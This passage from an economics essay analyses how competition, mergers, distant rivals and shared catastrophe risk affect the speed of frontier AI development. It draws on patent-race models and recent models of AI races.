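These models also leave out any danger from the technology. A firm that wants to slow down for safety might feel that a follower prevents it, so a distant rival could affect the leaders' speed even if it had little chance of winning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow AI development, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). But in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which includes a shared risk of disaster, a leader may pause even though its follower keeps racing.

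### The rival's ideas and chips

A developer's exit can also change how much progress the leaders make with a given amount of effort. Chinese developers publish papers and release open models, which American firms can study for free. Without these spillovers, the leaders would have to find more ideas themselves, so they might spend more on research and still advance more slowly.

Open models may also push the leaders to innovate. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that open-source software had this effect on sellers of closed software, who had to offer something the free version lacked. The comparison is reasonable but only an analogy. It also concerns open products in general, and American firms release open models too.

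Those American releases might not continue in the same way. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) presents an economic model of a firm's decision to release an AI model openly. In it, a firm is more likely to keep its AI model closed when that model is far better than the open alternatives. If the best open alternatives are Chinese, their disappearance would widen the American firms' lead. Those firms could then close their models and lose the spillovers from each other's releases as well as from China's. The paper also implies that small firms may find it profitable to build new AI models when the open ones are mediocre, but probably not when they are very good. The loss of Chinese open models might therefore bring in new developers, who would partly replace the missing rival.

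*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect more openness instead. In its economic model, customers can adapt a later rival's AI model more cheaply when the established developer is more open. Without that rival, the established developer has less to lose by being open. But this argument is weak if only the Chinese developer leaves, because openness would still help the other American leaders.

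Chips that the Chinese developer can't buy may go to the leaders. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute. If the 879,000 chips approved for Chinese companies had gone to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead, they would have added about 20% to the compute that the three firms had at the end of 2025, counting each chip as one H100. That would have raised their pace by about 9%.

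The true effect would probably be smaller, because other buyers would get some of the chips and the leaders' own stocks have grown since 2025. Exporters certify that sales to China don't delay American orders. If they are right, blocking those sales would not speed up deliveries to the leaders, at least until chipmakers had time to use the freed factory capacity for American orders. Still, any extra chips would make the leaders faster, even if they had no stronger reason to race.

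### Several leaders and a fringe of smaller firms

Cavenaile and colleagues' model is closer to the actual situation. Each industry has one or more large firms and a "fringe" of many small ones. The large firms innovate step by step, and a small firm can become a large one through successful research. The researchers fitted the model to American data from 1976 to 2004, then changed one feature at a time to see how innovation would respond.

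One experiment made the fringe more competitive by raising its productivity from 53% of the industry leader's to 60.5%, its estimated level before 1995. Large firms' innovation fell by 23.5%, and annual economic growth fell from 2.31% to 1.83%. Prices fell from 44% above cost to 32% above cost, so firms had less profit to gain from innovating. This implies that weakening the fringe makes large firms innovate more.

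This happens partly because a large firm can't escape competition from the fringe by innovating. The model keeps the fringe's productivity at a fixed percentage of the leader's, so when the leader improves, the fringe improves in proportion. The fringe takes business from the large firms but gives them no reason to innovate faster. A large firm that faces only the fringe does no research in this model.

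In another experiment, the researchers made it cheaper for small firms to become large. The average number of large firms in an industry rose from 2.1 to 2.8, their innovation rose by 36%, and growth reached 2.74%. Average profitability barely changed, and the researchers attribute the increase to the escape-competition effect, because large firms had more close rivals.

Removing a distant rival can therefore encourage or discourage innovation, depending on whether the rival was likely to catch up. A Chinese developer that always stayed eight months behind by copying the leaders would resemble the fringe, and its exit would encourage the leaders to innovate. If the developer was likely to reach the frontier, its exit would remove a future close rival and discourage innovation. DeepSeek's low prices are consistent with a developer that stays behind, but one that was likely to catch up could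 also charge low prices.

These percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. They compare long-run averages across the whole American economy, and the number of large firms changes too. In the experiment with a stronger fringe, the number of large firms falls by 11%, so part of the drop in innovation may come from large firms having fewer close rivals. A fringe of thousands of small firms is also quite different from a single Chinese developer with a well-known model.

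### When each answer holds

The leaders' effort stays about the same if they compete hard on price with each other, can't win many of the distant rival's customers and have closer rivals. American frontier firms clearly meet the last condition. They may not fully meet the first, judging by Anthropic's accounts.

When a distant third rival is removed, the two leaders race less if the rival was keeping their prices down while they were level, or if it had a real chance of overtaking them. The price effect requires the leaders to be avoiding a price war already, because otherwise they earn no profits while level that the rival's removal could increase. The threat of being overtaken matters more if the rival might discover a new method than if it can only copy old ones.

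Removing the third rival would lead the leaders to innovate faster only if they can win its customers and get enough chips to serve them. They also have to keep competing for those customers, because if they simply shared the new business, they would benefit from staying level with each other.

All of these effects are smaller if the leaders expect the rival to return. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that limits on compute can keep a developer behind permanently only on tasks where further improvement always remains valuable. On tasks where performance eventually becomes good enough, the limits only delay the developer. A leader that expects only a delay can't count on keeping the rival's customers, and still has a reason to build up a lead before the rival returns.

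## What theory predicts when research is concentrated in fewer firms

If a distant rival drops out, the leaders still compete with each other. If two leaders merge or one goes bankrupt, the survivors have fewer close rivals, and the industry may also have fewer laboratories. A firm with no close rival has less reason to hurry, but it may have more chips for research, so the effect on the pace of innovation isn't obvious.

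### Profits as a source of research money

Schumpeter thought large, dominant firms were better able to pay for research. As Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, research often fails, and monopoly profits help cover the losses. Most firms also fund research from their own earnings. Outside investors know less about a project than the firm does, and may suspect that the firm offers them only the projects it doesn't want to fund itself.

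Gilbert doubts that bearing the risk of research requires a monopoly. About 70% of drug research programmes never earn back their cost, but investors can spread the risk by holding shares in several drug companies. Shapiro's *Competition and Innovation: Did Arrow Hit the Bull's Eye?* (2012) adds that the argument for monopoly is much weaker now that capital markets, including venture capital, are so developed.

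Frontier AI firms plan to spend far more than they have earned. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend at least $542 billion, which is almost twelve years of revenue at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. How much such a firm can spend depends on the profit investors expect, and they may expect more from a firm with one rival than from a firm with four.

High research spending can also be the reason an industry has few firms. In a model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that Gilbert describes, n identical firms each pay for the same cost-saving discovery, and none can stop the others from using it. If the firms just break even, the industry spends 1/(nε) of its sales on research, where ε is the percentage by which the quantity sold falls when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 1, an industry with two firms spends half of its sales on research, and one with four spends a quarter.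 But merging four firms into two wouldn't necessarily double the share, because an industry in this model has only two firms if research costs too much for a third to break even.

### What a monopolist gains from an innovation

In a hypothetical market, one firm sells an AI service that costs it $8 a unit to provide. Buyers would use 12 billion units a year if the service were free, and 1 billion fewer for every dollar added to the price. The firm's most profitable price is $10, which earns it $4 billion a year. Someone then finds a way to cut the unit cost to either $6 (a small improvement) or $2 (a large one), and gets exclusive rights to it.

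An entrant with the small improvement has to charge just under $8, because the old firm can still sell at that price. An entrant with the large improvement would choose to charge $7 even without a rival, so the old firm doesn't constrain its price. Economists call an improvement this large a drastic innovation.

| Profit, $ billion a year | Small improvement | Large improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, if nobody innovates | 4 | 4 |
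| Monopolist, if it innovates | 9 | 25 |
| Entrant, if it innovates | 8 | 25 |
| Monopolist, if the entrant innovates | 0 | 0 |
| **Gain from innovating:** entrant | 8 | 25 |
| **Gain from innovating:** monopolist with no threat of entry | 5 | 21 |
| **Gain from innovating:** monopolist that would otherwise lose to the entrant | 9 | 25 |

Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, considered a monopolist that nobody can threaten. Because of the replacement effect, it gains $4 billion less from an innovation than it would if it had no old profit to lose. An outsider would gain more than the monopolist, $8 billion rather than $5 billion in one case and $25 billion rather than $21 billion in the other. Arrow also proved that the shortfall never exceeds the old profit and is proportionally smaller for larger innovations. A frontier AI firm that expects its next models to earn many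 times what its current ones do therefore loses little of its incentive to the replacement effect.

Arrow's proof applies to innovations that lower the cost of making an existing product. With a new product, a monopolist can sell the old and new versions to different customers, as AI firms do with cheap and expensive models. In the market analysed in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist has more incentive to innovate than a newcomer competing with the old product's seller if, and only if, the new product is better than the old one. Gilbert notes that this advantage disappears when the new product makes the old one obsolete. That case may be closer to AI, where a frontier model version loses most of its market share within a year.

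Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist will pay to keep a newcomer out. They assume instead that an entrant can bid for the innovation too, and that whoever spends most on research is certain to get the patent. If the monopolist loses, its profit falls to zero, so in the example it would pay up to 9 for the small improvement, while the entrant would pay only 8. Economists call the monopolist's stronger incentive the efficiency effect. The effect vanishes with the large improvement, because whoever wins has the market to itself.

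This result holds only if the patent blocks every other way into the market and there is a single incumbent. John Vickers showed that when many similar firms already compete, a newcomer will outbid them for a small improvement. Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that firms can transfer patents. If they can, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, presumably because it can sell the patent to the monopolist afterwards.

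Frontier AI has several leaders and no patent that shuts everyone else out, so the efficiency effect is probably weak in research. It could be stronger in the market for scarce chips, which go to the highest bidder. Gilbert cites German studies that found a similar split, with newcomers spending more than established firms on their own research but less on licences for other people's technology.

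Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that research spending raises the chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. Until someone succeeds, the monopolist keeps earning its existing profit, so it has less reason than the entrant to hurry. She showed that the monopolist invests less than the entrant if the innovation is drastic. For smaller innovations, Gilbert says it is easy to construct examples in which the monopolist invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

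The result depends partly on how soon the entrant is likely to succeed. In a hypothetical race of this kind, the firms compete for the small improvement's profits, the interest rate is 10%, and doubling the pace of research quadruples its cost. If research is so expensive that the discovery takes about eight years on average, the monopolist works 15% slower than the entrant. If the same pace costs a tenth as much, the discovery takes about ten months and the monopolist works 3% faster than the entrant, because it will soon lose its old profit anyway and has little to protect by waiting. With the large improvement, the monopolist works slightly slower than the entrant in both cases.

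Reinganum (1985), in *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, extended the argument to a series of innovations, each of which displaces the previous leader. In that model, the current leader always invests less than each challenger. But Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, finds that the leader invests more than any outsider when anyone can join the race and the leader can commit to its research spending in advance. So if outsiders could really enter, a firm that stays ahead for years may still be investing heavily in research. In frontier AI, however, the cost of compute keeps most outsiders from entering.

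All these arguments assume that managers maximise profit. The economist John Hicks wrote that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life, and a manager who wants a quiet life will innovate only under pressure. But Gilbert describes a model in which managers can be "techno-freaks" who overspend on new technology because they enjoy it, and competition restrains them by making bankruptcy more likely. An AI company whose founders want to build powerful AI for its own sake might speed up if it had a monopoly's profits to spend.

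### Patent races with more or fewer firms

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race between any number of identical firms for a single prize. Each firm pays for its research once, at the start, and a larger payment gives it a higher chance of making the discovery in any month. When more firms join a race of two or more, each firm invests less. The discovery still comes sooner, because the new firms add more to total effort than the existing firms cut.

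Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed the model so that each firm spends at a steady rate until one wins, rather than paying up front. With this change, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals. More rivals make research a worse bet for a firm that pays up front, because it loses its money if a rival wins, whereas a firm that pays as it goes stops paying when the race ends. It also gains less by holding back when it has more rivals, since the race may be over before it gets another chance.

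The earlier hypothetical race for a single prize, without its distant rival, shows both patterns. The prize is again worth 1 and the interest rate is 5%, but firms now pay p²/2 for research at rate p, either once or every year.

| Number of firms | Each firm's rate, paying up front | Average wait | Each firm's rate, paying as it goes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 36 months | 0.27 | 44 months |
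| 2 | 0.50 | 12 months | 0.68 | 8.8 months |
| 3 | 0.47 | 8.6 months | 0.80 | 5.0 months |
| 4 | 0.43 | 7.0 months | 0.86 | 3.5 months |

(The two halves of the table aren't comparable with each other, because a cost of p²/2 paid once is not the same as p²/2 paid every year.)

AI firms pay in both ways, signing contracts for chips years ahead and paying for staff and electricity as research goes on. We therefore can't use the models to predict whether OpenAI, for example, would increase or reduce its effort if two of its rivals merged. In each model, though, having fewer firms delays discovery, and going from two firms to one causes by far the longest delay.

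Part of the delay comes from closing laboratories, which a merger need not do. If one owner ran all three laboratories in the pay-as-you-go race, the average wait would be 24 months, compared with 5 months for three rivals and 44 months for a single laboratory. The owner goes slowly because slow research is cheaper and it has no rivals to beat. A more impatient owner would move much faster. With an interest rate of 50%, the single owner would take 9 months and the three rivals just under 5.

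The race models also leave out experience, so a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of discovery today, as Fudenberg and colleagues point out. Gilbert describes a later model by Ulrich Doraszelski in which experience does help, and a leader with a lot of experience may cut back on research while a follower spends more to catch up.

### Duplicated work and parallel attempts

When several firms research the same thing in secret, each pays for results that a single firm could pay for once. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, adding firms raises the industry's total research spending, but each firm cuts its production costs by less. Such duplication could matter a great deal in AI, where experiments use much more compute than final training runs, and rival laboratories are probably running many of the same experiments.

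But laboratories that seem to be duplicating each other's work may be making separate attempts at an uncertain goal. Suppose three approaches to a problem each have an independent 30% chance of working. If three laboratories each try a different approach, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 30% if they all try the same one.

A single laboratory could also try all three. Gilbert describes a model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which the number of approaches doesn't depend on the number of firms, though only under strict conditions. In practice, one organisation may find it hard to pursue several approaches at once. Intel's chief executive Andrew Grove wanted to develop two competing kinds of processor design, RISC and CISC, to keep his options open, but the company dropped RISC because pursuing both was too difficult.

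Arrow thought a research effort should start with many different studies, because nobody yet knows which is best, and drop the less promising ones as results come in. Choosing well requires the results of every project, which competing firms won't share. So his argument favours many approaches with open results, and neither secretive rivals nor a laboratory with one plan provides both. By this standard, a merged AI firm would do better than separate ones if its teams kept pursuing different approaches and could see each other's work.

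### Pooling the compute

Merging also puts more chips behind each experiment and training run. A hypothetical calculation gives an idea of how much this could be worth, again assuming that progress rises with the square root of research compute:

frontier speed = (research share × compute)^0.5

Suppose a firm's speed is the square root of its research compute, and three equal firms each have 1 unit of compute and give half of it to research. Each moves at a speed of 0.71. A merged firm with 3 units and the same research share moves at 1.22, or 1.73 times as fast, so it makes two years of a separate firm's progress in about 14 months. It would be slower than the separate firms only if it cut its research share to less than a third of what it was, from 50% to under 17%.

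The real firms aren't equal. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, a firm that pooled the chips of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would be about 1.6 times as fast as OpenAI alone.

A merged firm that kept all its customers wouldn't need to cut its research share, because it would also have all three firms' chips to serve them with. But it might still choose to. In the race above where one owner runs three laboratories, research spending falls by 96%, and by 73% even at a 50% interest rate. That race is for one fixed prize, though, and a firm that earns more with every improvement would have more reason to keep doing research.

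The merged firm might also buy fewer chips in later years. If it ended up with half the compute and half the research share, it would be 13% slower than the separate firms. Bad management has the same effect as having fewer chips, and a laboratory that wasted two-thirds of its research compute would lose the whole advantage.

The formula also leaves out the fact that the frontier moves with whichever firm does best. It treats three separate firms as no faster than one of them, as if they all ran the same experiments and got the same results. If luck makes each firm's yearly progress vary with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the best of three firms will on average progress about 25% more than a typical one. That alone would reduce the merged firm's advantage from 1.73 to about 1.4. Separate firms also already get some of the benefits of pooling through spillovers.

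Finally, firms can gain the use of a rival's chips without a merger. If a frontier firm failed, the others could rent its data centres and would still compete with one another.

Shapiro argues that antitrust authorities should presume that a merger between two of very few research rivals slows innovation. The firms could rebut this by showing that they would combine complementary assets or be better able to protect their discoveries from imitation. An AI merger could plausibly meet the test if one firm had better researchers and the other had idle chips. It would be harder to meet if both were short of chips and wanted a larger pile. (The presumption also has to square with the record of actual mergers, which is mixed.)

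### A single national project

Some proposals would go further and combine all the leading Western laboratories, possibly under government control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. Pooling Western compute would speed the project up, but bureaucracy and the loss of innovation from having fewer projects would slow it down. Forethought doesn't estimate either effect and concludes that the net effect is unclear.

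The history of military research gives some reason to worry about the lost variety. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation recalled that before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money, and the Army Air Corps flew them against each other. Later the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings and only occasionally paid for two designs, as with the Atlas and Titan missiles. Arrow cites Hitch's view that governments tend to avoid risky research and centralise too much, though Hitch thought better policies could fix the centralisation. A national AI project could also fund rival teams, and Forethought expects some racing between teams to continue inside it.

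China's response could also change the pace. Forethought suggests that China might merge its own laboratories or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. If the American project pulled further ahead, it could go more slowly later, when the systems became more dangerous. But a government that had created the project to beat China might find slowing down politically difficult, even with a comfortable lead.

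## Models in which racing carries a shared risk of catastrophe

In the patent races of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, the worst that can happen to a firm is that it loses the prize and the money it spent. An AI race could end much worse if a firm built a system that it couldn't control, because the damage would reach its rivals too. When one firm's speed raises the risk of catastrophe for every firm, each has a reason to slow down that the patent-race models leave out. But a firm that slows down alone bears the whole loss from falling behind, while all the firms benefit from the lower risk.

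### Winning by taking fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of such a race. Each team starts with a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.2, its AI has a 20% chance of working and an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

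A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose three teams have publicly known capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. To beat it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.1, giving it about a 10% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 20% chance of a success worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.1, so the second team has no reason to undercut the leader. In general, the leader's safety level is its capability gap over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

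That rule doesn't depend on the weakest team's capability, so if that team drops out, the chance of disaster stays at 80%. If the second team drops out instead, the leader's gap grows to 0.6 and it can take every precaution. Two equally capable leaders would take no precautions, with or without a distant rival behind them.

A distant rival does matter if nobody knows it is distant. When teams know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses 0.33 when there are three teams and 0.5 when there are two. If one of three teams leaves, the chance of disaster therefore falls from 67% to 50%, even if that team had no real hope of winning.

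Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capabilities. In this case, adding teams can make the race safer if capability matters enough, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The model does not include time. A team gets ahead only by being more capable or less careful, so the model can show how risky a race is but not how long it lasts.

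### How large a reduction in risk justifies a month's delay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the timing of the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research throughout the period. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Every firm's compute doubles every six months.

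In the model, a capable system adds risk every month it exists, and training a stronger one adds further risk. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A slower firm therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends longer at that level. In the main version of the model, the extra knowledge matters more than the extra time. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even firms acting together would go at full speed.

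The model adds up the hazard month by month. A hazard of 1% a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month is how much this total would fall if every firm took one month longer. A firm accepts a month's delay only if that value is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month, which is what a firm loses by getting its money a month later. N, the number of firms, multiplies r because each firm creates only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a delay by one firm removes only one Nth as much hazard as a delay by all of them. Delay therefore has to reduce the hazard N times as much before it is worthwhile for a single firm.

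The rest of the formula describes the contest for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. N − 1 is the number of rivals the firm could take the prize from. The last term, π, is the prize as a share of everything the firms stand to earn. Gan sets it at 0.5 for three firms, so the winner gets half the industry's value and the firms divide the other half equally.

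For three firms, the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule that slowed all three together would leave their odds of winning unchanged and would be based on all of the hazard they create, so a reduction in risk of only 0.25% would be enough to justify a month's delay.

| | Reduction in hazard needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
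|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing firms | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing firms | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing firms | 10.6% or more | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three firms is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing firms spend half their compute on capability research. He then chose κ so that three firms would do so. The model's own results are the differences between that row and the others.

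Four firms go at most slightly faster than three, and five go no faster than four, because the firms have no more compute to move into research. They put 95% of their compute into capability and 5% into safety, which leaves none for serving customers. No real firm could do this for long, since customers help pay for the chips, but the model leaves out revenue earned during the takeoff period. A firm that needed that revenue would put well under 95% of its compute into capability.

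The gap between racing and a common rule also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, racing firms need a reduction of 1.7% a month, which is about seven times what the common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the main version.

### What happens to the hazard when a firm leaves

Each firm in this model has its own compute, so the row for two firms describes an industry that has lost a third firm and its chips, not one in which two of three firms have merged. If two firms had the chips of three and kept the same research share, Gan's formula for arrival dates would give a takeoff period of about 25 months instead of 27.7, which is still longer than the 18 months for three separate firms.

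Much more depends on how the model divides the hazard among firms. In the main version, the number of firms doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. When three firms become two, each firm's part of the hazard rises from a third to a half, so it has more reason to be careful. Taken literally, this means that OpenAI's research would become 50% more dangerous if a rival closed. Gan assumes this to separate the firms' incentives from the physical effect of having more laboratories, and he also tries the alternative, in which each firm's hazard stays fixed.

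The contest's part of the required reduction is then 6.75% a month for two firms, 7.5% for three, 7.2% for four and 6.75% for five. It peaks at three because adding firms has two opposing effects. A month's head start adds less to each firm's chance of the prize, which lowers the required reduction. But each firm also has a smaller chance of the prize and expects to earn less overall, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe, which raises the required reduction.

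With a fixed hazard per firm, two firms would take about 20 months, judging by the research shares Gan reports for similar values. Most of the difference between 27.7 and 18 months therefore comes from how the main version divides the hazard. In the cases he calculated, from one firm to five, the total risk still rises with every added firm because each adds its own hazard.

### Removing a distant rival under a shared hazard

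The firms in Gan's examples start level, but his contest formula also works for firms that don't. If firms A and B are level and C is a year behind, their chances of winning the prize are about 42%, 42% and 17% with κ at 0.075.

Arriving a month earlier raises a firm's chance of winning, p, by about κp(1 − p). For A, p(1 − p) is 0.243 while C is in the race. After C leaves, A and B each have a 50% chance, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. Arriving a month earlier therefore adds 1.8 percentage points to A's chance while C is in the race and 1.9 after C leaves.

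A's overall position changes a little more, because it now has a better chance of the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. The gain from arriving a month earlier falls from 2.43% to 2.25% of everything A expects to earn. The contest alone would therefore make A and B race slightly less. The result is nearly the same with C only eight months behind. Even if C had been level with the others, the gain would have fallen only from 2.5% to 2.25%.

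The effect on the hazard is separate and depends on the hazard's source. The next table adds this effect to the contest, using the same discount rate. The takeoff periods are approximate because they are interpolated between Gan's results.

| Source of the hazard | Reduction A needs for a month's delay, with C → without C | Takeoff period, with C → without C |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three firms creates a fixed amount | 8.0% → 7.5% | 19 → 20 months |
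| Only A and B create any | 5.4% → 5.0% | 26 → 28 months |
| The total is fixed, and the remaining firms divide it equally | 8.0% → 5.0% | 19 → 28 months |

In the first two rows, A's part of the hazard doesn't change when C leaves, and the race slows by only a month or two. The large slowdown in the last row requires C's part of the hazard to pass to A and B, which is hard to justify when C is a Chinese developer that has run out of chips.

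C's exit makes the world safer in the first row because C no longer adds its own danger. But this added safety gives A no further reason to change its speed, because the chance that C causes a catastrophe reduces A's expected earnings by the same proportion at any speed.

### Racing towards an outcome that nobody wants

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that share a fixed pool of resources, so a new firm adds none of its own. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed in total, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

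The earlier merger calculation, in which pooling three firms' chips made research 1.73 times as fast, assumed that the share of compute going to research would stay the same. In this model, a merged firm would have fewer rivals to outrun and would move some of that compute into safety, so the speedup would be smaller.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. With more firms than that, the race is so dangerous that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there, yet the firms keep racing.

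In a hypothetical race among four firms, the winner has a 40% chance of a success worth 100 to itself alone and a 60% chance of a catastrophe that means a loss of 100 for every firm. Winning is therefore worth 40 − 60, or −20. A firm that races with a one in four chance of winning expects 10 − 60, or −50. If it drops out while the others continue, it expects −60, because it still faces the risk of catastrophe but can no longer win. Each firm therefore stays in, although all four would be better off if none of them raced.

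Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that firms with more compute can devote more of it to safety as well as capabilities. A limit on chips could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only two or three leaders, even though it would delay AGI.

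In the example, a firm loses 60 on average from the catastrophe whether it races or not, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) concludes from a related model that a race stops only if firms have to bear the losses from ruin privately. Without that liability, even a larger catastrophe doesn't deter the firms in the model. Tan also calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile for a firm.

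### Leaders that let their rivals catch up

Firms in the models so far choose once and can't react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk may increase as the technology gets further ahead of safety research.

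A firm's profit grows at a rate α when its own technology advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival's does. Suppose that α is 40% a year, β is 30% a year, and safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each advances faster by half of full speed, so its profit growth rises by half of 40% − 30%, or 5 percentage points a year. If the risk of catastrophe from racing is less than 5% a year, the extra growth is worth the risk to each firm, and the firms can't sustain the slower pace.

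When the hazard is above 5% a year, both firms would be better off pacing. But a firm gains more from racing if it expects its rival to race whatever happens. The rival's technology will keep cutting into the firm's profit either way, so it compares the hazard with half of the full 40%, or 20% a year. Between 5% and 20%, each firm therefore does what it expects the other to do. Above 20%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even against a rival that never did.

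The two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. When the risk increases with distance, Fudenberg and Koh compare these limits with an average they call the effective hazard. If safety research speeds up, both limits fall, because the firms give up less growth to keep pace with it.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed, because catching up raises its profit and adds no danger, since the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. The leader might first race a little further ahead, but it then pauses until safety research or the other firm catches up. It gives up its lead because it expects the other firm to pace alongside it once they are level. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because the wait would not be worthwhile.

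Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down to let its rival catch up, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns only about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down, but that loss is enough to make it race from the start.

The same formulas give a surprising result for a firm with no rival at all. Its profit grows by the full α, with nothing subtracted for a competitor's progress, so it would race at any hazard below 20% a year. Two firms could agree tacitly to pace at 6%. (This assumes that a firm's profit would grow as fast without a competitor as with one. It might not, because part of the growth may come from taking the competitor's customers.)

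Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide what they have built. Suppose a firm's technology becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead before its rival notices. With a discount rate of 15% a year and the other numbers as before, two firms facing a hazard of 6% can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than about eight months. At a hazard of 10%, the delay can be as long as about 40 months, because the firms would lose more from a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the firms could reveal progress before deployment. The slower development that Anthropic's chief executive and others called for in 2026 may depend on this kind of openness.

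### Releasing a system to find out whether it is safe

A firm can also move more slowly than is in its own interest. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release systems they have already built. Each can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. The firms' technologies may be so similar that a failure at one suggests a problem at the other.

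Suppose that serving the whole market with a safe system earns 1 in each period, and that releasing an unsafe one to the whole market costs 1. Private tests always detect a fault, so firms learn nothing from an early release that they wouldn't learn by waiting. But a firm that releases alone in the first period keeps 70% of the market if both systems prove safe. The technologies are fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.5.

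If each system has a 52% chance of being unsafe, a firm that releases early and alone can expect to lose 0.04 at first and gain 0.07 from its head start. Both firms release early, even though they would earn more in total if both waited. At 55%, the expected loss at first is 0.10 for a firm that releases early alone, or 0.05 each if both release early and divide the market. The gain from a head start is about 0.065, which is between those two losses, so each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. At 60%, both firms wait.

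When tests are unreliable and the systems are nearly identical, each firm may prefer that the other go first. Suppose that the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe, that tests catch three quarters of unsafe systems, and that an early firm keeps 60% of the market. One firm's expected earnings are then:

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
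| **Firm releases now** | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **Firm waits** | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn 0.07 each. They would earn 0.10 each if both released now. Waiting could still be better for the public, because a firm's liability may cover only part of the damage from an unsafe system.

A firm can free-ride in this way only if it can learn something about its own system from a rival's. The leaders would learn little from a distant rival that released a weaker system months later, so losing that rival would barely change their release dates. Losing a close rival could bring a release forward, because the remaining firm would have nobody else to learn from. The model covers only release dates, not the pace of research.

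### Assumptions behind the disagreements

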